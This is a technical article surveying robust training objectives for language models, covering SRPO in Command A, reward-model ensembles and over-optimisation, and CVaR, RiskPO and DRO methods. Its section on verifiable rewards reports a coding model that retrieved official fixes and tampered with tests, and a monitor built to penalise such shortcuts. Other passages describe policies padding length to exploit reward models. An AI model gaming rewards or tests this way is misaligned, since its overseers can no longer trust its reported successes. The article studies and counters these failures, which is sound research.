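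The squared error also explains why the source of the answers doesn't matter when data is unlimited and the model is flexible enough. The underlying equation can then hold for every pair at once, however often each pair occurs. A real model can't fit every pair exactly, so the composition of the dataset will still have some influence. Choi and colleagues saw a small effect even in the example with three answers, because their samples were finite.

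### Evidence for SRPO and where Cohere used it

Choi and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested it on news summaries. After five rounds of self-revision, GPT-4 preferred the SRPO model's summaries to human ones 90% of the time, 15% more often than DPO's. The gap was smaller on the Reddit data, as expected if the benefit comes from robustness to a change in the data. But these results include the effect of revision, a skill that SRPO trains and DPO doesn't. Without revision, SRPO's lead over DPO and IPO on difficult chat prompts was 4%. The summary experiments also used a $\beta$ of 0.1 for DPO and 0.01 for SRPO, so the methods weren't equally free to move away from the reference model.

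Cohere used SRPO at two stages of Command A's post-training. After supervised fine-tuning of a general model, it tried four preference losses (DPO, IPO, SRPO and the older SLiC), found that SRPO did best across its evaluations, and chose an SRPO checkpoint. It reports no scores for this comparison. Cohere then trained specialist models for code, safety, mathematics and other areas from that checkpoint, averaged their weights, and put the merged model through a final polishing stage.

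Cohere used SRPO again in the polishing stage, training on pairs made from the model's highest- and lowest-scoring answers. It alternated SRPO with online reinforcement learning on a KL-penalised average reward. Cohere credits polishing with the largest improvement in safe and helpful behaviour, but polishing also included supervised fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much SRPO contributed.

Cohere used IPO instead of SRPO for the safety specialist, after finding that IPO and DPO performed similarly there. It used DPO for the multilingual specialist. In polishing, Cohere also dropped prompts with low average reward, which probably removed some of the cases where the model did worst. However, when it searched for the best way to average the specialists' weights, it gave more weight to specialists in domains where the merged model was underperforming. This resembles a worst-group objective,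 although Cohere did it by manual search rather than with a loss.

Command A is therefore a counterexample to the claim that commercial developers never use explicit robust objectives. The survey of six model reports found no such objectives, but Cohere had published this one before most of those reports appeared. Command A shows that a min-max preference loss can work at 111 billion parameters and be little harder to implement than DPO. It is weaker evidence that developers use such objectives to prevent rare failures. Cohere chose SRPO for its results across evaluations, its robustness and its ability to revise answers. It uses "robustness" to mean that the result doesn't depend on how the answers in the preference dataset were sampled.

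### Preference losses in other released models

Several other developers have included a preference stage, usually with DPO. The details below come from the outlines in Interconnects and the report on JD.com's model, *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026).

| Model | Date | Preference stage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | DPO in each of six rounds, with no online reinforcement learning |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
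| Command A | 2025 | SRPO at two stages; DPO and IPO for some specialists |
| Olmo 3 | Late 2025 | DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| JoyAI-LLM Flash | April 2026 | DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2026 | Reinforcement learning on human preferences, after other reinforcement learning |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | None in the outline, which has two rounds of distillation |

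Cohere is the only developer in the table that names a min-max loss. The table can't show that these developers ignored noise, though, because an outline that lists "DPO" doesn't rule out label smoothing.

*JoyAI-LLM Flash* uses a worst-case rule elsewhere in its pipeline, to grade code for pre-training. A language model scored each sample ten times, and JD.com kept the lowest score. A file whose scores varied therefore got a lower grade than one with the same average but consistent scores. The rule only selects training data, so it doesn't make the model's objective robust.

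An option in a software library is much weaker evidence of use than a released model. Wu and colleagues published their code and say Dr. DPO takes one extra line, but that doesn't show whether any developer has used it. Conservative and robust DPO both become plain DPO when the assumed flip rate is zero, so a library could offer both while most of its users trained with neither. The table leaves out the defaults of public libraries such as TRL, open-instruct, verl, OpenRLHF and NeMo-RL. Those defaults would matter most for small teams. Cohere trains its models with its own software, so its use of SRPO would not have shown up in any public library.

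Developers can also reduce noise before it reaches the loss. For comparisons of tool use, Cohere takes a majority vote of at least three annotators. If each annotator is wrong 10% of the time and they err independently, a vote of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. For mathematics, Cohere checks the solutions with programs and other models so that no pair is accidentally inverted. It found this checking critical in preference training but not in supervised fine-tuning. That fits the formulas, because a flipped pair pushes directly against what the model has learned from the correct ones.

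### Whether DPO is disappearing

Finbarr Timbers, who worked on Olmo 3, says in the Interconnects conversation that DPO began to disappear from the leading recipes after DeepSeek's R1. Developers now tend to put preferences into the reward for reinforcement learning. If he is right, DPO variants matter less for frontier models than one would expect from the number of papers about them.

Lambert's explanation is that DPO is most useful for cleaning up after a rough earlier stage. The Olmo team fine-tuned its model on text from other developers' models, which differed greatly from what the base model would have written, and DPO smoothed out the result. A developer who generates fine-tuning data with its own models has less to repair. Lambert presents this as a hypothesis, and he still recommends DPO to teams building a recipe from scratch with limited compute.

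Timbers doubts that developers dropped preference tuning for good reasons. He points out that Nvidia reported large gains from the human-preference stage of Nemotron 3 Super, and suspects that fashion mattered more than careful ablations. JD.com was still using DPO in April 2026, and closed developers may also use it without saying so.

Wrong labels also affect methods that train a reward model instead of using DPO. A reward model trained on comparisons usually has the same loss as DPO, with the difference in scores as the margin, so a flipped label has the same effect and the same corrections apply. Cohere used one of these corrections, label smoothing, to train the reward model for Command A. For the most reliable comparisons, the training target is a 99.9% chance that the labelled winner is better, instead of 100%. This corresponds to a flip rate of 0.001, and it stops the loss from pushing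 the gap between two scores beyond about 6.9. For less reliable comparisons, Cohere took the labels from a group of reward models.

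## Experiments with reward-model ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Even with clean labels, a reward model can misjudge responses unlike those in its training data. A developer can guard against this by training several reward models and lowering the reward where they disagree. Academic and industrial researchers have found that such ensembles reduce over-optimisation, but that the models in them often make the same mistakes. Developers of recent models also combine several reward signals, but mostly for other reasons.

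### Over-optimisation curves

The standard measurements date from the GPT-3 era and come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which tested how far a developer can optimise against a learned reward before real quality falls. Human labels for every measurement would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, optimised a language model against a proxy, and used the gold model to check whether the responses had improved.

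They optimised by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two formulas. As an illustration, take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$. The gold score rises to 1.25 at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses, and is back at zero by $d = 5$. The proxy score keeps climbing long after the gold score has turned.

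Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had only the effect of stopping earlier on the same curve, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the number of comparisons, and that the same rise and fall also occurs in direct preference methods, which have no reward model.

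Random noise explains only part of the problem. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A response with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected gold score of only 2, but a higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold score. This kind of noise therefore can't make the gold score fall as the proxy score rises, so the proxies must also make systematic errors on the responses they score highest.

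### Three ways to combine reward models

Averaging helps with the random part. If five proxies have independent noise, their mean has a noise variance of 0.2, and a mean score of 4 corresponds to an expected gold score of 3.3 instead of 2. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the mean with two more cautious rules. For scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ on the same response, the rules are

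$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

Suppose three reward models give response A scores of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and response B scores of 4.0, 3.0 and 0.5.

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.50 | B |
| Minimum | 1.90 | 0.50 | A |
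| Mean minus 0.5 times the variance | 2.00 | 1.42 | A |

The variance rule ranks A above B only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.23. This threshold depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the means but quadruples the variances. The rule also has the odd side effect that a higher score can lower the reward. If the highest score for B rose from 4.0 to 5.0, B's reward would fall from 1.42 to 1.14, because the variance penalty would rise by more than the mean.

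Averaging the scores from an ensemble of reward models is risk-neutral, so it does not count as an explicit robust objective. Taking the minimum score does count, because it uses the worst case over a stated set of reward models. Penalizing the variance of the scores also counts, because it gives low scores more weight than their share of the ensemble. Both of these methods protect only against errors in the reward, not against rare bad responses.

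Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from the entropic risk measure, applied here to the spread between reward models. With $\beta$ for the strength of the adversary's penalty, the combined reward is

$$\tilde r = -\beta\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-R_i/\beta}\Big)$$

The exact formula tends to the mean as $\beta$ grows and to the minimum as $\beta$ goes to zero. The variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$ approximates it, and is exact when the uncertainty about the reward follows a normal distribution. The variance rule can give a reward below the lowest score in the ensemble. At $\beta = 0.2$ the exact formula gives B a reward of 0.72, while the variance rule gives −2.92, although no reward model scored B below 0.5. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because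 a few scores are too little data to estimate the finer shape of the distribution well. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five members. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't test whether this choice of $\lambda$ works in training.

The minimum and the variance also require the reward models to have a common zero, but ordinary training doesn't give them one. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the gap between two scores, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores on one prompt without changing its fit. Suppose the third model in the example adds 3 to both responses. It still scores A 1.4 points higher than B, but the three models' scores are now 2.0, 2.1 and 4.9 for A and 4.0, 3.0 and 3.5 for B. The minimum and the variance rule both switch to B, while B's mean score remains 0.5 higher than A's. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein,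 Nagpal and colleagues (2023) address this by adding a small term to the reward model's loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Taking the minimum score separately for each response is also stricter than taking the lowest average score that any one reward model gives the policy. If a policy produces two responses equally often, and one model scores them 1 and 0 while another scores them 0 and 1, each model gives the policy an average of 0.5. The average of the per-response minimums, however, is 0.

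### Results with synthetic and human labels

Coste and colleagues built on the gold-and-proxy design. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, their policy 1.4 billion, and their proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. They trained five proxies on the same data from 46,000 prompts, varying only the random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

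With best-of-$n$ sampling up to $n = 12{,}500$, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% on clean labels and up to about 75% on noisy ones. (The abstract gives the maximum as 70%.) Using the ensemble's minimum score or a variance penalty led to no over-optimisation in these tests. Using the mean score did lead to over-optimisation on noisy labels, though it still beat a single model. The percentages depend on where the gold score's zero is set, so they suggest a sizeable gain but don't measure how much better a user would find the answers.

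Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules alone reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering performance, whereas a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which did lower performance. The ensemble's benefit also added to the benefits of larger reward models and more data.

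Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, used human preferences and a wider range of ensembles. They pre-trained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A "pretrain ensemble" combines reward models from five different pre-training runs, while a "finetune ensemble" combines five from the same pre-training run. The tasks were helpful dialogue, summaries of Reddit posts and factual summaries of news.

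The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. For Reddit summaries at the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They diverged once optimisation changed the responses. Two reward models from different pre-training runs disagreed about which of 16 responses was best more than half the time, for both Reddit summaries and dialogue.

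Best-of-$n$ sampling on Reddit summaries gave these win rates against the starting policy, as judged by a larger reward model:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of a finetune ensemble | 87.3% |
| Mean of a pretrain ensemble | 90.0% |

The pretrain ensemble thus removed about a third of the losses and the finetune ensemble about a seventh. The rule for combining scores mattered less. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall, although cautious rules did slightly better with smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. In these experiments, most of the benefit came from having diverse reward models, and little from being pessimistic when they disagreed.

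Under reinforcement learning, some policies trained on ensembles still scored worse on the larger reward model even as the reward they were trained on rose. This happened least with pretrain ensembles. A second evaluator, a general language model not trained on the preference data, showed more of this decline. An evaluator trained on the same preferences as the ensemble may share its errors and give high scores to the same flawed outputs. The gold model in the synthetic set-up has a similar limit because its scores are correct by definition, which may be one reason Coste and colleagues reached the more optimistic conclusion.

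### Why the members fail together

Reward models trained on the same comparisons learn the same accidental patterns. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five kinds of reward hacking that their ensembles didn't prevent. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, but after reinforcement learning about half of the policy's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries and left out numbers, which made false statements easier to avoid.

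Shared errors limit how much averaging can help. In the earlier noise example, suppose half of each proxy's noise variance is common to all five. The mean then has a noise variance of 0.6, and a score of 4 corresponds to an expected gold score of 2.5 instead of 3.3. Averaging infinitely many such proxies would raise it only to 2.7.

The cautious rules don't solve this, because they respond to disagreement and the members agree. Suppose annotators slightly preferred longer summaries, and three reward models learned to add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for every extra 100 words. A summary with 1,000 unnecessary words gains 9, 10 and 11 points. The minimum rises by 9, and the reward under the variance rule with $\lambda = 0.5$ rises by 9.7. Under the minimum, more padding always increases the reward. The variance penalty grows with the square of the added length, so padding eventually stops increasing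 the reward, but only after 15,000 extra words.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation moves the policy into that region. Using reward models from different pre-training runs helps because they start with different internal representations, which may lead them to extrapolate differently. But they still learn from the same annotators, and if those annotators overrate confident answers, changing the random seed won't correct that bias.

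### Weight averaging and later work

Running five reward models takes five times as much memory and computation as running one of the same size. With five models, a group of 128 rollouts, the size Microsoft uses, would need 640 scores per prompt. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) cites this overhead as the reason to look for an uncertainty estimate that needs only one reward model. Other researchers share most of the network between ensemble members. According to the review in *UMM-RM* (2025), ensembles that add small trained components throughout a shared network resist reward hacking better than those that put several scoring layers on top of one.

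Weight-averaged reward models (WARM), which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, take no more computation to run than a single reward model. The developer fine-tunes several reward models, averages their parameters and uses the resulting network. For linear models, this gives the same score as averaging the models' scores, but for deep networks the results can differ. WARM can make the reward more reliable on unfamiliar responses, but it produces only one score, so the developer can't penalise disagreement between models. Hahami and colleagues describe this as trading information about uncertainty for robustness. Eisenstein and colleagues add that work on weight averaging had covered only reward models from a single pre-training run, which were less diverse in their experiments than models from separate pre-training runs.

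Google's open-weight Gemma models are a natural place to look for WARM. Even if Google used it for all of them, their objective wouldn't be explicitly robust, because the policy would still maximise the average score from a single reward model, with no minimum or uncertainty penalty.

More recent work has mostly looked for better measures of uncertainty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the internal features of a single reward model. It compares a response's features with those of responses from the supervised fine-tuned model, and subtracts more reward the further they lie outside the usual range. This addresses the main weakness of ensembles, since a summary ten times the normal length would lose reward even if every reward model gave it a high score. But an unusually good answer can lose reward for the same reason. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware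 Alignment* (2025) gets uncertainty estimates either from ensembles or from prompting a language model.

Results from 2026 don't settle whether ensembles would help a frontier model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents when the reward is reduced wherever an ensemble or the annotators disagree, but it tested agents in small grid worlds, not language models. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) does study language models, using an ensemble of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models to provide both the reward and the measure of uncertainty. It warns about a different kind of caution, keeping a model close to its reference during training on a fixed dataset, which can make reward hacking worse when the model later trains on its own rollouts.

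### Several reward signals in released models

Cohere's group of reward models for Command A is the closest case so far to an ensemble in a released model. Cohere used the group to label comparisons, which is different from penalising disagreement among the reward models while the policy trains.

For *GLM-5*, Zhipu AI combines three kinds of reward signal: rules, trained reward models and generative reward models. In general conversation, it wants responses to be correct, emotionally intelligent and up to the standards of the particular task, such as translation or role-play. Zhipu AI says that blending the signals offsets the weaknesses of each, but it gives no formula for the blend and mentions no penalty when the scores disagree. In the reasoning stage, Zhipu AI assigns each problem a judge or checker based on the problem's domain and source, and the reward is 0 or 1.

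DeepSeek also matches the reward to the task. *DeepSeek-V4* describes specialists trained with reward models "tailored to specific success criteria". For tasks that are hard to check by program, DeepSeek uses the model being trained as its own generative reward model. It trains judging and answering together, so the judge improves as the policy does. But the two share all their weights, which is an extreme version of the problem with finetune ensembles. A gap in the model's knowledge may lead it both to write a false claim and to approve it.

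Reward signals form an ensemble, in the sense of the 2023 experiments, only if they estimate the same quantity. Disagreement then suggests that at least one estimate is wrong. If a rule gives a response 1 for correct formatting and a reward model gives it 0.3 for helpfulness, the gap isn't evidence of uncertainty, because a well-formatted answer can be unhelpful. A variance penalty would lower the response's reward just because it is better in one respect than in another. When a developer routes each prompt to a single judge, there is only one score, so disagreement can't be measured.

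Combining different kinds of signals can still prevent some reward hacking, since a policy that exploits flaws in the reward model may fail a factual check. The amount of protection depends on how the scores are combined. In an equally weighted average, a flattering answer that scores 1.0 for style and 0.4 for accuracy ties with one that scores 0.7 on both. Taking the lower of each answer's two scores would favour the second answer. Microsoft's safety rule similarly prevents a high helpfulness score from making up for a policy violation.

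### Whether checkers removed the need

The usual rule for coding tasks, that a program must pass every test, already amounts to taking the minimum score over tests, although developers present it as the definition of success and not as a guard against uncertain rewards. Ensembles might seem unnecessary with verifiable rewards, because a unit test has no random seed and should give the same result on every run.

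*The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) found that these rewards also have over-optimisation problems. The team trained a coding model on real software problems and rewarded it when the tests passed. The model found shortcuts even though the team had already removed later commits from the project histories and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. In 4.3% of rollouts it retrieved material containing the solution, and 72.3% of those rollouts passed, compared with 60.0% overall. Rollouts in which it tampered with the tests passed only 47.3% of the time.

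The Qwen Team then added a monitor that reads the full record of a rollout (commands, network requests, opened files and edits) and penalises known shortcuts. After each training interval, a reviewing agent looks for new shortcuts, and the team adds them to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. The total is derived from the other two rows.

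| Share of rollouts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests using a monitored shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without one | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitored model scores almost 8 points lower on the tests alone, but 20 points higher when only passes without detected shortcuts count. During the unmonitored run, the pass rate could stay high while clean performance fell sharply late in training, the same pattern as in the reward-model curves. The 20-point improvement may be somewhat overstated, because the same monitor is used to identify clean passes. A shortcut missing from its list would escape the penalty and count as a genuine success.

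Tests can also misrepresent the task without any cheating. Some of the team's software problems referred to private discussions that the model couldn't see, and some tests required the model to reproduce a spelling mistake from the original code. These faults were much more common among tasks that the model never solved. A developer who gave unsolved tasks extra weight, as a worst-group objective would, might therefore put much of that weight on broken tasks.

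The Qwen Team looked for faulty tasks with a judge that inspects the project and votes several times, which is a small ensemble of one model's answers. Extra information helped more than extra votes, which can remove chance errors but can't supply facts the judge lacks. When the judge checked whether the tests matched the instructions, moving from three votes to five raised its F1 score, which accounts for both missed faults and false alarms, from 75.0 to 78.4. Keeping three votes but showing the judge some worked examples and the correct solution raised the score to 81.2.

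Developers still depend on judgement where no test exists. For web pages, policies learned to write ever longer code because judges given only the code and screenshots rewarded it. The Qwen Team avoided this by having the judge evaluate recordings of a browser clicking through the page. For long programming projects, the team found that the evaluating agent sometimes repaired the code before grading it or explained away failed tests. For everyday requests, it trained directly on user feedback rather than distilling it into a reward model, reasoning that a stronger policy would exploit the gap between the reward model and what users want.

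From this experience, *The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve. Its experiments cover only one company's models and can't establish such a general claim, but they show that checkers haven't eliminated reward errors. An ensemble of checkers wouldn't have caught the most successful shortcut, retrieving the official fix, because the retrieved code is correct and even independently written test suites would all approve it. The monitor caught this shortcut because it checked how the model had obtained the code.

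## Experiments with tail-risk and worst-group objectives

Ensembles and monitors are meant to make the reward more accurate. CVaR, the entropic measure and DRO instead keep the reward as it is and change how much each outcome counts. Researchers have tried all three on language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Training that gives more weight to bad responses made them rarer, though mostly in small models writing short texts. Researchers have done more work on training that gives more weight to the best response, mainly because it helps models find solutions to hard mathematics problems.

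### CVaR over the responses to one prompt

Chaudhary and colleagues applied CVaR to language models in 2024. Their method, as Liu and colleagues describe it, ranks the sampled responses by reward and updates the policy on the worst fraction $\alpha$. Liu and colleagues reran it on Pythia-70M, training a separate policy for each of five values of $\alpha$. The table compares the policies trained on the worst 10% and the worst 90% of responses. Higher scores are better.

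| Task | Worst fifth, trained at 0.1 | Worst fifth, trained at 0.9 | Worst four fifths, trained at 0.1 | Worst four fifths, trained at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety questions (harm cost, sign reversed) | 8.48 | 5.57 | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Toxic prompts (toxicity, sign reversed) | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.086 | −0.094 |
| Film reviews (probability of positive tone) | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

On the first two tasks, the more cautious policy did much better in the tail and slightly better on the broader measure. On film reviews, it gained 0.37 in the tail and lost 0.10 on the broader measure, but the two film-review scores for the policy trained at 0.9 can't both describe the same set of responses. If the worst fifth averages 0.29 and the worst four fifths average 0.89, the responses in between must average 1.09, and a probability can't exceed 1. The scores also varied by about 0.25 between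 random seeds. The comparison includes no policy trained on the plain average, so it doesn't show the full loss in performance from risk aversion.

Liu and colleagues replace the ranking with a small network that predicts the threshold of the bad tail. At $\alpha = 0.1$, each response above the threshold raises it by one unit and each response below lowers it by nine, so it settles where one response in ten falls below it. The policy gets no extra reward for how far a response exceeds the threshold, while any shortfall counts tenfold. When they trained a separate policy for each $\alpha$, this version beat the ranking method in most cases.

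Their single policy, which takes $\alpha$ as an input, scored 8.54 on the worst fifth of responses to safety questions, compared with 8.58 for a ranking-based policy trained specifically for that level. The single policy needed about 1% more parameters and 8% more training time than one fixed-level policy. Liu and colleagues report comparable results for Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored most of these experiments with the task's own reward or cost model, so some of the improvement could be over-optimisation. As a check, they had a separate language model judge the responses to safety questions, and the specialised policies won 52% to 56% of comparisons.

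### Searching for rare bad responses

A policy that writes a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts will rarely produce one during training, so ordinary reinforcement learning has little chance to correct it directly. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, therefore train a second model to find such answers. Its target is the distribution

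$$\sigma(y\mid x) \propto \pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-\lambda r(x,y)}$$

which favours responses that have a low reward but that the policy might still write. Suppose 1% of the policy's responses score −5 and the rest score 5. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the bad responses make up 60% of the target.

Each update raises the average reward as usual and also lowers the probability of responses from the target, with a coefficient $c$. The gradient of the entropic measure $\rho_\lambda$ is $-\frac{1}{\lambda}\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}[\nabla\log\pi]$, so with exact sampling and no KL penalty the method maximises

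$$\mathbb{E}[r] + c\lambda\,\rho_\lambda(r)$$

for each prompt. This is the mean plus a multiple of the risk-averse entropic measure, so the method counts as an explicit robust objective over responses. The second model reduces the sampling problem that makes tail objectives expensive.

Zhao and colleagues first tested the idea on DistilGPT2 with one prompt and two-token answers, where they could calculate the probability of offensive words exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly and then stalled, while the new method kept reducing it at almost the same average reward.

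They then used 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial, to train a 135-million-parameter model to write up to 20 tokens and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write up to 100. The baselines included PPO, a simpler policy-gradient method, and versions with extra penalties for low rewards. The new method gave a better trade-off between average return and the share of very low-scoring responses, although for the smaller model this was true only where bad responses were already rare. It also seemed to reduce the success of an automated jailbreak attack, but that test used only 10 prompts.

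Each training step takes roughly twice as much computation as a baseline step, so Zhao and colleagues gave their method half as many policy updates. This made little difference under strong KL penalties, which had brought the models close to convergence. With weaker penalties, the method fell far behind baselines that had the full number of updates. They also cite the danger of one-in-a-million failures, but evaluated each of the larger models on only 10,000 responses, too few to measure such a rate. A developer who used the method at scale would also have to prevent a leak of a model trained to produce harmful text.

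### How RiskPO gives 0-or-1 rewards a spread

With 0-or-1 rewards, a tail measure over the responses to one prompt depends only on the pass rate. Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, try to create a richer distribution by adding up rewards across questions:

1. The policy writes ten answers to each of five questions, and a checker scores every answer 0 or 1.
2. The algorithm shuffles the answers and deals them into ten bundles, each with one answer to each question. A bundle's score is its number of correct answers, from 0 to 5.
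3. The algorithm updates two running thresholds, $a$ and $b$, which track the scores at the 20% and 80% points of the distribution.
4. Each bundle with score $R$ gets an advantage of 0 if $R \ge b$, of $R - b$ if $R$ lies between $a$ and $b$, and of $(a-b) - 1.5\,(a-R)$ if $R$ is below $a$.
5. Every answer in a bundle receives the bundle's advantage, and a clipped update follows, with no KL penalty.

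If the model solves half of all questions, the thresholds settle near 2 and 3. Bundles with 0, 1 and 2 correct answers then have advantages of −4, −2.5 and −1, and bundles with more correct answers have an advantage of 0. The formula gives extra weight to the worst fifth of bundle scores and zero weight to the best fifth, so it meets the test for explicit robust objectives.

I don't think applying a risk measure to bundle scores shifts training towards hard questions, as Ren and colleagues intend. One model might solve every question half the time, while another always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. In a bundle of five randomly drawn questions, each answer is correct with probability 0.5 under either model, independently of the others. Both models therefore have the same distribution of bundle scores, including a 1-in-32 chance of a 0, so any risk measure applied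 to those scores gives them the same value.

The update has the same problem. A correct answer raises its bundle's advantage by 1.5, 1 or 0, depending on how many of the other four answers are correct. Those answers belong to other randomly drawn questions, so the increase doesn't depend on the question's own difficulty. Averaged over many bundles, easy and hard questions get equal weight, and the expected update before clipping is a multiple of the update for the plain average. To favour hard questions, a developer could bundle questions of similar difficulty, because a correct answer to a hard question would then usually appear in a low-scoring bundle.

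When every answer to a question fails, GRPO gives them all zero advantage. Bundling avoids this, but the failed answers' advantages then differ only because of the other questions in their bundles, so they don't reflect which wrong answer was closest to being right.

RiskPO still did better than the methods it was compared with in the published tests. Ren and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Its average accuracy over six benchmarks was 46.7% with RiskPO, 40.4% with GRPO and 43.9% with DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 questions each, and three extra correct answers on them account for 60% of RiskPO's lead over DAPO. RiskPO's gains over GRPO were about one point each in programming and in geometry with images, which was tested on a 3-billion-parameter model.

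Something other than risk aversion may explain these gains. RiskPO kept its answers more varied during training, possibly because sharing advantages within bundles adds noise. On the two easier mathematics benchmarks, removing the extra weight on the worst fifth lowered RiskPO's average from 68.3% to 67.2%, still above GRPO's 66.6%. Some of RiskPO's 1.7-point lead over GRPO may also come from tuning, because Ren and colleagues used the same two benchmarks to compare bundle sizes, thresholds and tail weights, and the default settings scored best in every comparison.

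RiskPO and GRPO had almost the same mean reward on the training data, but RiskPO scored higher on the lower tail. Bundles of random questions can't show this pattern, because the distribution of their scores depends only on the mean reward. Ren and colleagues may have measured the tail over questions, in which case RiskPO did better on hard questions and correspondingly worse on easier ones.

### Worst-case prompts and preference data

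The distributional methods guard against differences between the training data and the data encountered in later use. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) lets an adversary reweight each training batch, with a radius $\rho$ that limits how much weight the adversary can move. In a batch of ten preference pairs, every pair starts with a weight of 0.1. At $\rho = 0.2$, the adversary moves all the weight from the two pairs with the lowest loss to the pair with the highest, which then has a weight of 0.3. At $\rho = 1$, that pair has all the weight.

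Mandal and colleagues applied this to reward models, PPO and DPO, using Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B. They trained the reward models and DPO policies on 400,000 comparisons. These are accuracies for Gemma-2B, in percent:

| Radius | Reward model, average of four categories | Reward model, difficult chat | DPO, data like the training data | DPO, unfamiliar chat data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.3 | 45.0 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
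| 0.2 | 72.9 | 42.5 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 33.5 | 62.2 | 64.4 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 32.3 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The best robust reward model gained 0.6 points on average, about the size of the standard errors. Its reasoning score rose from 66.8 to 71.4, but its score on difficult chat, the weakest category under standard training, fell. A larger radius made the reward model much worse, perhaps because the pairs with the highest loss include wrong labels and near-ties. With PPO, the best gains on two unfamiliar datasets were 1.2 and 1.7 points, and increasing the radius had no consistent effect.

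DPO improved more. Its accuracy on familiar data rose with the radius, which is odd because protecting against a worst case should reduce that accuracy somewhat. The standard DPO run may have learned too slowly. Pairs with a high loss produce larger updates, so putting more weight on them would speed up learning even if users never sent unfamiliar prompts.

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, consider changes in what users prefer, since a model trained mostly on one population's choices may serve another poorly. They propose two versions of DPO with different adversaries. The first adversary is limited by KL divergence and can only reweight existing comparisons. The second is limited by Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another, so it can also shift a comparison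 to a nearby one that isn't in the data. The Wasserstein version therefore gives some protection for prompts the developer never collected, if the data includes similar ones.

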